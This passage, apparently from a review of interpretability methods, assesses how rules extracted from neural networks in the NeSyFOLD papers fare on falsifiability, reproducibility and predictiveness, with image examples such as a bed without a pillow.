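Extracted rules are missing from the table. They would get a "yes" for falsifiability, since a single photograph can contradict a rule that claims to match the network exactly, and measuring fidelity can refute one that claims an approximate match. They would get a "maybe" at best for reproducibility, because the NeSyFOLD papers largely don't test whether the rules are consistent. Their predictiveness depends on how well they perform on untried combinations, such as a bed without a pillow.
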